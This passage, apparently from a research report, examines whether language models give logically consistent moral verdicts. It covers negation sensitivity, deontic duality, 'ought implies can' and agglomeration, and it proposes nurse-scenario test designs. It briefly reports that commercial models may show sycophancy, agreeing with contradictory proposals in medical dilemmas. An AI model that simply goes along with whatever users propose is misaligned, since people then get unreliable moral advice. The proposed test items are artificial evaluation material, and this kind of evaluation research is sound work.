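The proxy classed 102 replies as endorsements, but 39 of them were not, which gives the over-count of 38%. In 25 of those 39, the reasoning opposed the act. The coders also found 26 replies, 13% of the sample, in which the reasoning contradicted the decision. Small open-weight models wrote 21 of these, nearly a third of those models' replies in the sample. In such a reply, a model might "disagree" that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. The prompt did not define what "agree" and "disagree"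 referred to, so the model may have been disagreeing with the robbery.

Under the negated proposals, the coders found genuine endorsement in 32% to 36% of replies for every group of models, so the 77% and 100% for the small models mostly reflect mislabelled opposition and refusals. With all the models combined, genuine endorsement fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", whereas the proxy rose from about 28% to 42% if each model counts equally. The human-coded comparison is rough, because the reported percentages imply that only 48 of the 198 replies came from affirmative proposals.

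### Do the two rates have to add up to one?

Elkins and Chun also propose a simpler check using p₀, the rate at which a model agrees with "should do X", and p₁, the rate at which it agrees with "should not do X". They hold that p₀ + p₁ = 1 for a coherent responder, given that the model must agree or disagree and almost no replies treat the act as merely permissible. On the first two proposals, the NSI is the size of the sum's deviation from 1, since endorsement is p₀ under the first and 1 − p₁ under the second. The pooled deviations are −0.54 for the small open-weight models, −0.08 for the American ones and +0.16 for the Chinese ones.

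Deontic logic requires less than this, because a judge who thinks the act is optional rejects both proposals. The rates need only satisfy p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1. For a panel of coherent judges, any shortfall from 1 is the share who consider the act optional. The table below applies this limit to the rates that Elkins and Chun published. This report adds the sums for individual dilemmas and the comparison with the limit.

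| Dilemmas and models | Agree "should" | Agree "should not" | Sum | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, small open-weight | 24% | 23% | 0.46 | Yes |
| All, American | 25% | 66% | 0.92 | Yes |
| All, Chinese | 37% | 79% | 1.16 | No, over by 0.16 |
| Robbery, small open-weight | 52% | 0% | 0.52 | Yes |
| Robbery, American | 40% | 2% | 0.42 | Yes |
| Robbery, Chinese | 25% | 59% | 0.84 | Yes |
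| Soldier, small open-weight | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Soldier, American | 50% | 12% | 0.62 | Yes |
| Soldier, Chinese | 48% | 75% | 1.23 | No, over by 0.23 |
| Medical, all commercial | 41% | 93% | 1.34 | No, over by 0.34 |

(The first three sums use the published deviations, so two of them differ by 0.01 from the rounded rates beside them. In the soldier's dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians.)

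The ranking reverses. The small open-weight models have by far the largest deviation, but a coherent panel could have produced their pooled answers if 54% of its members thought the acts optional. The Chinese models, which Elkins and Chun describe as the least sensitive to simple negation, are the only group whose pooled answers no coherent panel could have produced. The largest excess in the table comes from the medical dilemmas, the domain with the lowest average NSI. One of these dilemmas is whether to break a patient's confidence after he describes plans to assault someone. However we pair the commercial models' medical answers, at least 34% of the pairs combine agreement that the act should be done with agreement that it should not.

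The human coding gives some reason to take the Chinese models' excess seriously, because the proxy matched the coders' judgements best for those models and worst for the small open-weight ones. But the excess is based on only four models and 14 dilemmas, and Elkins and Chun give no interval for it. They do give one for a related comparison, between all the negated and all the affirmative proposals. For the Chinese group it runs from −16.7 to 4.1 percentage points, which includes zero. One of the four models, GLM-4.6, deviates by only 0.01, so the other three must average about 0.21.

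The pooled sum is an average over combinations of model and dilemma, so if it is above one, the sum is above one for at least one combination. There can still be violations when the pooled sum is below one.

### Were the acts optional?

For the small open-weight models, the lone "permissible" verdict in the coded sample supports Elkins and Chun's view that optional verdicts cannot explain the swings. The sample seems to contain 66 replies from these models. If 54% came from judges who thought the act optional, that would be about 36 replies. Even if only one in ten of those judges had said so, the coders should have found three or four such replies, but they found at most one. The same reasoning is much weaker for the American models, because a shortfall of 0.08 corresponds to only about five replies out of 66, and it would not be surprising if the judges said so explicitly in none of them.

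The format also makes such statements unlikely. A model that considers an act optional has to answer "disagree" to either proposal before it writes its reasoning, which will tend to support the answer already given. If it has just disagreed that a man should do something, it will probably list reasons against doing it, and a coder will reasonably mark the reply as opposed. In one of the dilemmas, a parent in poverty must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a badly paid one that fits his pacifist values. Many people would say that he may choose either. With cases like this in the set, a single "permissible" verdict in 198 suggests that the prompt made such verdicts less likely, although the 23 uncertain or refusing replies show that models could give answers other than the two offered.

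Ordinary usage also gives Elkins and Chun some support. "I don't think he should rob the store" normally means he should not rob it, and a model that uses "disagree" in the same way should produce a sum of one. But this is a conversational convention, so a test that depends on it should state it in the prompt.

If the small models did not treat the acts as optional, their many rejections need another explanation. Elkins and Chun suggest that the models react to words such as "rob" and fail to process the "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an earlier audit with the same scoring method, gives a similar explanation for open models that disagreed with "should not" proposals 80% of the time. The pooled rates fit this explanation, since a model that ignored "not" would agree with both kinds of proposal equally often, and the small models agreed with 24% of one kind and 23% of the other.

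The individual dilemmas do not fit the explanation that the small models ignored negation. In the robbery dilemma, these models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never with "should not". In the soldier dilemma, which Elkins and Chun cite as a case of ignored negation, the figures were 100% and 0%. If those are normalised rates like the others in the paper, the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not, as a coherent supporter of firing would. A better guess is that "not" in the proposal makes these models more likely to answer "disagree", whatever the act. That would be a reaction to the wording of the proposal, related to the yes–no bias that Cheung, Maier and Lieder studied in moral dilemmas, which is a tendency to give the same word, yes or no, to a question and to its reversal. Asking only about "should" and "should not" cannot distinguish such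 a bias from a moral verdict.

The excesses need a different explanation, because in those cases the models agree too often. Elkins and Chun doubt that their results come from simple sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user proposes, since a sycophantic model would have agreed that the man should not rob the store. That is a good argument about the robbery, but in the medical dilemmas the commercial models agreed with both proposals more often than coherent judges could, which is what sycophancy would produce.

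The missing half of the set of questions could settle whether the shortfalls come from optional verdicts. By duality, the rates of agreement with "may" and "need not" follow from the other two:

p(may) + p(need not) = 2 − [p(must) + p(must not)].

Suppose a tester puts the 14 dilemmas to the small models again with "must" in place of "should", and the agreement rates for "must" and "must not" still sum to 0.46. If the sum is low because the models judge many of the acts optional, they should readily agree both that the man may rob the store and that he need not, and the rates for "may" and "need not" should sum to 1.54. If it is low because the models tend to disagree with any statement, the second sum will be well below 1.54.

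## Ought implies can

"Ought implies can" connects a moral verdict with a fact about the agent, whereas duality connects verdicts with one another. If a nurse is unable to do something, she has no obligation to do it. A model that accepts that she can't do something and still calls it her duty seems to break this rule, but whether it does depends on what "can" and "implies" mean. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), a study in deontic logic, takes these two questions from the logician Åqvist. In the system it examines, the principle holds if "can" means logical possibility but fails for a narrower notion that the study calls potential possibility.

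### What "can" means

Suppose a nurse has promised a patient that she will be at his home at noon to change a dressing. At 11:45 she is still fifteen minutes' drive away and her car has broken down. Van Berkel and Lyon work in STIT logic, which describes agents who "see to it that" something happens. If X stands for the nurse's being there at noon, three of their ten readings are:

- Logical possibility, OX → not O(not-X): she is not also obliged to stay away.
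- Actual possibility, OX → ◇X: it can still come about that she is there, whoever or whatever brings it about.
- Ability, OX → ◇[nurse]X: she has a choice open to her that would guarantee it.

It is logically possible for a person tied to a chair to open the window, since this involves no contradiction, but it isn't actually possible now. An eclipse of the moon is actually possible, but nobody has the ability to bring one about.

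If a passing driver might offer the nurse a lift, she may still be there at noon, but she cannot guarantee it by any choice of her own. A duty to be there then satisfies the actual-possibility reading but violates the ability reading. If the road is empty and no help can come, the duty violates both. In either case, it violates the logical reading only if she is also obliged to stay away. A test story therefore has to specify whether help might come.

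Some readings require more than ability. One requires control, which means the agent must also be able to see to it that she fails. A nurse locked in a ward overnight will stay there whatever she chooses, so a duty to stay trivially satisfies the ability reading but violates the control reading. Other readings are weaker, including one on which OX implies only that she *ought* to be able to do X. Someone who accepts this version can say that the stranded nurse is obliged to be there, as long as they also say that she ought to have been able to get there. Van Berkel and Lyon don't choose among the ten. The ability reading is the natural one for a test, because it is close to what people usually mean when they excuse someone who "couldn't".

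### What "implies" means

If "ought" entails "can", it does so in every context because of what the words mean. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) explains how to test such a claim. "Bachelor" entails "male", so competent speakers who know that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. Likewise, a judge who knows that the nurse can't be there at noon should always deny that she ought to be.

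Presupposition works differently, because a claim and its denial have the same presuppositions. "She has stopped smoking" and "she hasn't stopped smoking" both presuppose that she used to smoke. If "ought" presupposes "can", a judge who knows that the nurse is stranded should reject the question of whether she ought to be there, just as someone who has never smoked would reject the question of whether they have stopped. A test that allows only yes or no will record this judge as answering no or refusing to answer.

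The third option is that "ought" merely suggests "can" in conversation, usually because there is no point in urging people to do what they can't. A speaker can cancel the suggestion, so "she ought to be there, but she can't be" may be true and even natural, particularly when the speaker is assigning fault rather than giving advice. *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* (Bownds, 2017) summarises a similar view held by the philosopher John Turri, that people have responsibilities that exceed their abilities but it isn't worthwhile to encourage them to do the impossible. *Does ought imply can?* (Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, 2017) points out that inability should rule out obligation in all contexts if "ought" entails "can", but only in some if "ought" merely suggests it.

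### What people say about impossible duties

Most moral philosophers accept some version of the principle, but Buckwalter and Turri argue in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015) that ordinary people reject it. In the first of their eight experiments, 80 people read about Walter, who promised to collect Brown from the airport. Half of them read that a car accident had left Walter physically unable to go. All participants then chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the car-accident version, 80% chose "obligated, but not physically able", and when asked later, everyone agreed that Walter was literally unable to go.

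The result changed little across many variations, including whether the statements used "ought" or "duty" and whether a life was at stake. When a girl was drowning and the only bystander had been paralysed since birth, 95% said that he ought to save her but wasn't able to. The same share gave this answer when no human could have swum fast enough. But 74% denied that a paralysed bystander had a *legal* obligation to save the girl, so people weren't calling everything obligatory. Of those asked about blame, 97% chose "not blameworthy, and not physically able" for Walter. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that the commonsense principle may instead be "blame implies can".

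Kurthy and colleagues think the wording produced these results. In the story, someone makes a promise and then becomes unable to keep it, so "obligated, but not able" summarises it well even for someone who thinks the accident cancelled the obligation. When they repeated the experiment with the original wording, 88% chose that option. When they reversed the two halves of each statement ("not able, but obligated"), the share fell to 47.5%. When they replaced "but" and "and" with "even if" and "because", only 5% chose "obligated, even if not able".

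They also asked people what they had meant. Of the 31 people who chose "obligated, but not able" and accepted that Walter was literally unable, 23 said they did not mean he was still obligated after the accident.

In four further studies, Kurthy and colleagues first checked that participants understood that the agent was unable to fulfil the duty, then asked whether, in their personal opinion, the agent was "still" obligated. They also changed some details to rule out other ways of helping. The table shows the share of participants who judged that the agent had the duty while unable to fulfil it.

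| Case | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promised airport lift, then a car accident | 80% | 1% |
| Playground safety worker, paralysed near broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| Lifeguard who can't reach both swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Bystander, suddenly paralysed, and a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

The new wording had little effect by itself. In the playground case, 88% denied the duty when the options contained "because" and "even if", and 84% denied it when the options did not.

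Kurthy and colleagues argue that most of the remaining "obligated" answers don't count against the principle either. Some people explained that the lifeguard should at least *try* to save both swimmers, which is a different duty and one she can fulfil. Others took the bystander's paralysis for fear that he could overcome. These explanations are convincing for the answers they fit, but the researchers acknowledge that a few people did seem to mean that an impossible duty remained in force. The rerun also covered only the sudden paralysis, not the lifelong one. "He was obligated until he became unable" makes no sense for a man who could never have swum to the girl, so the 95% in the lifelong version needs another explanation. Perhaps people were again describing the story as a whole.

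### When the inability is the agent's own fault

Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, asked about a specific time and varied whether the person was at fault. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place thirty minutes' drive away. In one version he sets off in time but his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. People rated their agreement with the statement that at 11:45 it was "still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon". 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, while 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose.

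If "ought" entailed "can", whether Adams is at fault should make no difference, because Adams is equally unable to get there in both versions. Henne and colleagues conclude that the principle is not true by virtue of meaning. They suspect that philosophers accept it because they confuse "ought" with "blame" and overlook cases where someone is to blame for being unable.

Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, replies that people may have been thinking of what Adams ought to have done earlier. He cites a study in which Michael Hannon repeated the stay-at-home version. In that study, 70% agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown, but when Hannon offered them more precise statements, 58% of this group chose the statement that he ought to *have* met Brown, because he should have left earlier. That leaves at most 29% of the whole sample, still not a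 negligible share, who could have meant that Adams had a duty to do the impossible.

A second experiment by Chituc and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. They gave 195 people a single story in which a breakdown seems to stop Adams from keeping a promise, and excluded 29 who thought he could still keep it. Among the rest, "ought" ratings were correlated with blame (r = 0.24) but not with ability (r = 0.07). But with only one story, and with nobody left in the analysis who had said that Adams was able, judged ability varied so little that we should expect a weak correlation whether or not the principle is true. When Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed a third experiment, which used several stories, "ought" was correlated with ability as well (r = 0.32), among people who denied that the agent could do the act.

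### A test for language models

No published study appears to have tested this principle directly on language models. The nearest is probably *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame people deserved in 7,639 questions. The best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the human annotators 58% of the time. Yu and colleagues labelled many of the scenarios separately for whether the agent had a duty to prevent the harm and whether the agent was able to. In one of their four prompting strategies, they told the models to analyse both points before judging, but they scored only the verdicts on responsibility and blame.

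They also searched the internal activity of five small open models for directions that corresponded to these labels, then pushed the activity along each direction to see whether the verdict changed. Pushing along the "duty" direction reliably raised or lowered responsibility and blame at some layers in all five models. The "capacity" direction had the fewest reliable effects. This might mean that these models give too little weight to inability when they assign blame, or that the method did not isolate capacity very well. The result does not show whether the models would judge that people still have a duty they are unable to fulfil.

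The design that follows is therefore a proposal. It uses the nurse's promise with three endings, in all of which she is not at the patient's home at noon:

- **Able:** she sets off at 11:30. At 11:45 she is halfway there in a working car, but changes her mind and turns back.
- **Unable, no fault:** she sets off at 11:30. At 11:45 she is halfway there when her well-maintained car breaks down on an empty road, and no help can reach her before 12:30.
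- **Unable, own doing:** she decides not to go and is still at home at 11:45, thirty minutes' drive away, with no faster way to get there.

The nurse is at fault in the first and third endings but can keep her promise only in the first. If a model's verdict on her duty changes between these two, her ability is probably the reason. She cannot keep the promise in either the second or the third ending, so a change in the verdict between those two suggests that fault is the reason.

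The tester asks three questions about each ending, in separate conversations. At 11:45, could she still be at the patient's home at noon? At 11:45, was she still morally obliged to be there at noon? Is she to blame for not being there at noon? The first two questions specify a time to avoid an ambiguity in a study by Moti Mizrahi that Cohen discusses. People in that study tended to agree that a professor locked in a classroom "ought to keep his promise" to meet a student, "taking into consideration all the facts". That phrase doesn't specify whether the question concerns the time before or after the door locked.

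The promise should have the same wording in all three versions. Park and colleagues found that models were much less likely to identify an obligation when softer expressions such as "recommend" replaced words like "must", even where the context involved a real duty. The story should also make clear that the nurse knows her situation. Cohen points out that someone who justifiably but falsely believes she can do something may have a duty relative to her evidence, even though she can't fulfil it.

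### Which answers break the rule

| Could she? | Obliged? | To blame? | Breaks "ought implies ability"? | Breaks "blame implies can"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if "can" means at 11:45 |
| No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Either | Either | No | No |

The actual-possibility reading gives the same results as the ability reading here, because the stories rule out help from elsewhere. No set of answers to these three questions can violate the logical reading, so testing it requires asking whether the nurse was also obliged to stay away.

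The third row is what a defender of the principle would normally say about the nurse who stayed at home. At 11:45 she was no longer obliged to keep her promise, because she couldn't, but she is to blame because she made keeping it impossible. Buckwalter and Turri tested "blame implies can" only on an accident, where nobody was at fault. To cover cases where people cause their own inability, the principle would have to say that blame requires being able to keep the promise at *some* relevant time. The third row is consistent with that version.

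What counts as a violation also depends on what "implies" means. If it means entailment, the first two rows are violations in both of the unable endings. If it means presupposition, they are still violations, but the best answer to the obligation question is that the question doesn't arise, so the tester should offer that as an option. If it means conversational suggestion, neither row is a contradiction, and the tester can only record how often the model treats the suggestion as cancelled.

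Across many conversations, "ought implies ability" requires that p(obliged) ≤ p(able). Suppose a model classifies the stranded nurse as still able to get there in 2% of conversations and as obliged to in 40%. A panel of judges who all accept the principle could not produce this excess of 38 points. Because the story is meant to bring the rate for "able" close to zero, nearly every "obliged" adds to the excess, and a model that answers the obligation question at random will clearly fail. The ending in which the nurse can get there is included to catch a model that passes only because it always answers no.

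### Checking that the model has understood

The ability question also serves as a comprehension check. If a model says that the stranded nurse could still be there at noon, its answer about her duty is not evidence about the principle, and the tester should count that answer as a misreading of the story. But a correct answer in one conversation doesn't show that the model took the inability into account in another. The tester can repeat the obligation question right after the model has answered the ability question in the same conversation, as Kurthy and colleagues did with people. If the model then answers "obliged" much less often, it had probably overlooked the inability before.

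Even this check can fail. In the study of the drowning girl, 98% of people agreed that the bystander was literally unable to save her, yet about half of those who called him obligated seem to have thought that he could overcome his paralysis. A broken-down car leaves less room for such doubts than sudden paralysis. After each answer of "obliged", the tester should offer a choice like Hannon's, asking whether the driver was obliged at 11:45 to do something impossible or ought to have left earlier. Only the first answer violates "ought implies can". A separate question about whether she should telephone the patient lets the model affirm a duty that she can still fulfil.

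### Error or ordinary usage

A model may pass these checks and still give the answer that the nurse was obliged at 11:45 to be there at noon. If her car broke down, ordinary usage doesn't easily support that answer. Most people denied such duties when the question was clear about the time, both in the four later studies by Kurthy and colleagues and in the breakdown version used by Chituc and colleagues. Buckwalter and Turri's experiments got their high figures with a wording that many people did not take to be about a duty still in force.

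If she stayed at home on purpose, the same answer has more support. Depending on how precisely the question is put, between a minority and a modest majority of people share it, and some philosophers defend it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers on the Adams experiments, says in the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016) that many people find impossible duties unfair, but that he thinks morality is like that. A model that gives this answer disagrees with most moral philosophers but hasn't contradicted itself. Duality is different, because "she must report" and "she may stay silent" cannot both be true on any moral theory. Violations in the own-doing version should therefore have a separate score, as departures from a disputed principle. They become inconsistencies if the model also endorses the principle when asked about it in general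 terms.

The dispute matters much less when the nurse herself asks for advice. Henne and colleagues allow that a restricted principle may be true for first-person judgements about the present or future, and on Turri's view there is no point in urging her to do what she can't. If she asks a chatbot at 11:45, from the roadside or from her kitchen, what she must do now, "be there at noon" is a bad answer on every reading of the principle that these researchers defend, and the chatbot should tell her to ring the patient instead.

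## Agglomeration: from two duties to a joint duty

A nurse has promised two patients, Alan and Beth, that if their wounds reopen she will reach them within half an hour of their call. They live twenty minutes' drive from her clinic, in opposite directions, and nobody else can go. One day Alan calls at 11:30 and Beth at 2:30. If a model answers that the nurse must reach Alan in time and must reach Beth in time, but need not do both, it seems to have made a mistake.

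On another day, both patients call at 11:30, and the nurse can reach either one by noon, but not both. A model that gives the same three answers about this day may not have made a mistake, and some philosophers would say it has described her situation accurately.

### Agglomeration and its converse

Let A stand for reaching Alan in time and B for reaching Beth in time. Agglomeration is the step from OA and OB to O(A and B), and its converse is the reverse step. In the best-worlds picture, both steps are valid, because A and B both happen in every best world exactly when each happens in every best world.

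*Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008) accepts only the first step. It argues that if one duty is to post a letter and another is to water the plants, doing both is better than doing only one, so the duties combine. But it rejects the converse, that a duty to do both implies a duty to do each. Suppose a nurse ought to give a patient a sedative and then watch his breathing. If she isn't going to watch, the sedative could kill him, so it is odd to say simply that she ought to give it.

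The converse of agglomeration, from a joint duty to two separate duties, is a special case of a rule that logicians call inheritance. Under this rule, if doing X guarantees doing Y, a duty to do X implies a duty to do Y. Inheritance also implies that anyone with a duty to post a letter has a duty to post it or burn it. Someone who rejects inheritance for that reason can also reject the converse and still accept agglomeration, so a test should score agglomeration and its converse separately.

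Many inferences that resemble agglomeration fail, even though agglomeration itself sounds obvious. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* points out that Alice may be able to afford a Prius and able to afford a Camry without being able to afford both. The same is true of permission, since a nurse can be free to take her lunch break at noon and free to take it at one without being free to take it twice.

### From two duties to a contradiction

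When both calls come at 11:30, four claims lead to a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows:

1. The nurse ought to reach Alan by noon (OA).
2. The nurse ought to reach Beth by noon (OB).
3. If she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both (agglomeration).
4. If she ought to do something, she can do it (ought implies can, here in the sense of ability).

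The first three claims imply that she ought to reach both patients by noon. Together with the fourth, they imply that she can. But she can't, so at least one of the four claims is false.

The first two claims do not contradict each other, even though the nurse can't keep both promises in this case. The philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. The nurse's promises meet that standard, because on most days she can keep her word to everyone.

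Bernard Williams (1965) and Bas van Fraassen (1973) gave up agglomeration. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, quotes Williams's reason that nobody aware of such a conflict "in fact thinks that he ought to do both of the things". The nurse thinks that she ought to do each of them, and she can do each but not both. On this view, "ought" is like "can" in that it may hold for each act without holding for both together.

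Giving up agglomeration altogether would block some ordinary reasoning. Beirlaen takes an example from John Horty, in which the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and Smith, as a pacifist, ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to perform the service, but standard deontic logic can reach that conclusion only by first combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore allows agglomeration only for duties that the agent can fulfil together. Under his rule, the nurse has a joint duty if the calls come three hours apart, but not if they come at the same time.

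A contradiction can also be derived without agglomeration. Reaching Beth by noon means not reaching Alan by noon, so by inheritance the duty to reach Beth implies a duty not to reach Alan. The nurse then ought to reach Alan and ought not to, which breaks the rule that OX excludes O(not-X). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles behind this argument are more plausibly true by definition than agglomeration or "ought implies can". People who believe in dilemmas commonly reject inheritance in reply.

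E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead thought that dilemmas refute "ought implies can". On their view, the nurse can have a duty to reach both patients even if she cannot do so. Results from Kurthy and colleagues' version of the lifeguard case suggest that few people think this way when the question is clear.

Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman keep both principles and deny that the nurse has both duties. This is easy to accept when one duty is weightier. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind, and the duty to prevent harm outweighs the duty to return it. It is harder when a single rule produces both duties and nothing favours either, as with Alan and Beth. Zimmerman answers that the agent has only a duty to do one or the other. That fits common opinion about rescues, since few people would say that someone who can save only one of two drowning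 people does wrong whichever she saves.

### Why a conflict makes everything obligatory

A logician can't keep both duties just by dropping the rule that forbids conflicts from standard deontic logic. Agglomeration combines OA and O(not-A) into O(A and not-A), a duty to do something impossible. A contradiction implies every claim in classical logic, so by inheritance the nurse ought to do everything, including setting fire to the clinic. In *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, Vaz and Coniglio (2025) call such a logic deontically explosive. The best-worlds picture gives the same result, because no world satisfies both duties, and without any best worlds every act counts as obligatory.

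Giving up agglomeration stops the argument at its first step. Vaz and Coniglio study logics that stop the second step instead, because a contradiction in them does not imply everything. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli proposed the first deontic system of this kind in 1986.

Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, attach a reason to each duty. The nurse ought to reach Alan because of one promise and ought not to reach him because of the other. Different reasons can conflict in this way, but no single reason can require both. They doubt the step from two conflicting duties to one impossible duty, because a duty to do the impossible is arguably self-defeating, whereas two promises can clash by accident. Recording the reasons also makes it possible to resolve the conflict if one reason ranks above the other.

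Beirlaen's restricted rule blocks the explosion only if inheritance is also restricted. By inheritance, the duty to reach Alan implies a duty to reach Alan or sing. The nurse can fulfil that duty and also reach Beth, by singing at Beth's house, so the restricted rule combines the two duties. Since she can't reach both patients, she can fulfil the combined duty only by reaching Beth and singing. If inheritance takes account of travel times, it follows that she ought to sing, and the same argument works for anything else she could do at Beth's. If inheritance covers only what follows by logic alone, the argument fails, because her being in two places by noon is not a logical contradiction.

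If a tester combines all of a model's answers in standard deontic logic, a single conflict between duties will imply every duty, and the tester will count each sensible "no" elsewhere as a violation. It is safer to score each small set of answers separately.

### What researchers have tested

Searches of research preprints have turned up no direct test of agglomeration on language models' own moral verdicts, though one may exist elsewhere. Some studies come close. Ozeki and colleagues built a basic deontic task with eleven inference patterns, but each pattern has only one premise, and agglomeration needs two. Three of the patterns concern "or", and none concerns "and". Nokhiz and colleagues compared moral verdicts across conversations, but they asked "Is this morally correct?" and never whether someone had a duty to do two things together.

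De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026) collected 156 dilemmas, each with two incompatible duties, to train a model to argue about them. They did not ask the model about each duty separately and then about both together. Their dilemmas would suit such a test, but for now the two designs that follow are proposals.

### A test with compatible duties

The first test uses the day when the calls come three hours apart. In separate conversations, the tester asks whether the nurse must reach Alan within half an hour of his call, whether she must reach Beth within half an hour of hers, and whether she must do both. The tester also asks whether she *can* do both, to check that the model has understood the story. Every conversation should describe both calls, so that the model always judges the same situation.

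The three verdicts allow eight patterns. One pattern, yes to each duty and no to the joint duty, breaks agglomeration. Three others break the converse, because the model affirms the joint duty but denies at least one of the separate duties. Random answers would break agglomeration only one time in eight, so a low violation rate means little by itself. A better score is how often the model denies the joint duty when it has affirmed both separate duties, which for random answers would be 50%.

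A "no" to the joint question is hard to defend here, because Williams's reason for giving up agglomeration applies only to conflicts and Beirlaen's restricted rule still produces the joint duty. But the story must rule out ordinary excuses. If a second trip would leave the nurse too tired to drive safely, the joint question raises a danger that a model might reasonably overlook when judging one visit.

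A harder item has the same structure as Smith's case. The nurse must work either a night shift or a weekend shift this month, and she must not work nights because her medication makes her drowsy. Must she work a weekend shift? A model that accepts both claims but answers no has broken either agglomeration or inheritance, and we can't tell which from this item.

### A test with incompatible duties

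The second test uses the day when both calls come at 11:30. The tester asks the same questions, with noon as the deadline, and also asks whether the nurse must reach at least one patient. If the model correctly answers that she can't reach both, its other answers show which claim it rejects.

| Must she reach Alan? | Must she reach Beth? | Must she reach both? | Must she reach at least one? | What the answers give up |
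|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Agglomeration, at least for conflicts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ought implies can |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The duty to reach Beth |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The duty to reach Alan |
| No | No | No | Yes | Both separate duties, leaving a duty to reach one or the other |

A philosopher could defend any of these rows, though it would be strange to favour Alan or Beth when nothing distinguishes them. The error is to accept all four claims that lead to the contradiction. A tester can't detect this error from verdicts on the case alone, and also has to ask about the two principles in general terms. If someone must do one thing and must do another, must she always do both? Can anyone be obliged to do what she is unable to do? A model that affirms both duties, answers yes to the first question and answers no to the second has accepted all four claims,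 whatever its answer about reaching both patients. The first question should offer "only if she can do both" as an answer, because otherwise a model that holds Beirlaen's view would have no accurate answer to choose.

Asking a model in the first row whether the nurse must avoid being with Alan at noon shows how it handles the argument from inheritance. If the model answers no, it has rejected inheritance in this case. If it answers yes, it holds both that she must be with Alan and that she must not be with him, the dilemma pattern that some philosophers accept.

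The first row also has a more ordinary explanation. A model may answer yes to both duties only because each promise counts for something. The tester can separate this from a verdict with two differently worded questions:

- Does her promise give the nurse a moral reason to reach Alan by noon, even if something else outweighs it?
- Taking everything into account, must she reach Alan by noon, so that she acts wrongly if she doesn't?

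Only a yes to the second question counts as OA. If the model affirms a reason to reach each patient but denies at least one of the verdicts, its answers fit Conee and Zimmerman's view. There is nothing wrong with having reasons for two incompatible acts, and reasons need not agglomerate. For example, Alice may have a reason to buy a Prius and a reason to buy a Camry but no reason to buy both.

The phrase "taking everything into account" does not by definition rule out a dilemma. Someone could hold that, all things considered, the nurse has most reason to reach both patients, although she can't. To check whether the model's judgements really imply a dilemma, the tester can ask it whether the nurse will act wrongly whatever she does.

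### Checking the stories with a solver

The second test needs stories in which the agent can fulfil either duty but not both, and a logic solver can help to check this. For each dilemma, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a language model write formulas for the situation (P) and the two duties (D₁ and D₂). They then used the solver Z3 to check that P can be true together with D₁ and together with D₂, but not with both at once. Of 185 candidates from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, 156 passed. For the nurse, P would contain the driving times, the time of the calls and the fact that she can't be in two places at once.

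In a first batch of 130 synthetic dilemmas, 101 passed. In another 20, the formulas allowed the agent to fulfil both duties. The remaining nine had faulty formulas, mostly because the situation already ruled out one of the duties. Some of the 20 may be unsuitable for the compatible test, which requires all three formulas to be true together. Seven of them had no formula for the situation, so the fact that made the duties conflict may have been missing.

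As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge, the solver checks the formulas, not the story. If P states that the nurse can't reach both patients, Z3 will confirm a conflict even if the story mentions a colleague who could visit Beth. The formulas also can't express that one duty outweighs another, so the check treats Plato's borrowed weapon and the nurse's two calls alike.

The choice of formulas can even decide the philosophical question. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who feels obliged both to join the French resistance and to stay with his mother. The encoding makes each duty give way to the other, which leaves two possible worlds, one where he joins and one where he stays. Zimmerman would expect this result, but it follows from the encoding, so it isn't evidence against dilemmas. Joint fulfilment checking, as *Proof Theory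 and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) calls it, is safer for a tester. It tests only whether the agents can satisfy all of their obligations given the facts, and doesn't determine what they ought to do if they can't.

### Answer rates and confidence

Suppose that when the calls come three hours apart, a model affirms the duty to reach Alan in 90% of conversations and the duty to reach Beth in 90%. On a panel of coherent judges who accept agglomeration, 10% would deny the first duty and 10% the second. At least 80% would therefore accept both duties, and all of these would accept the joint duty. In general,

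p(both) ≥ p(Alan) + p(Beth) − 1.

If the judges also accept the converse, the rate for the joint duty can't be above 90%.

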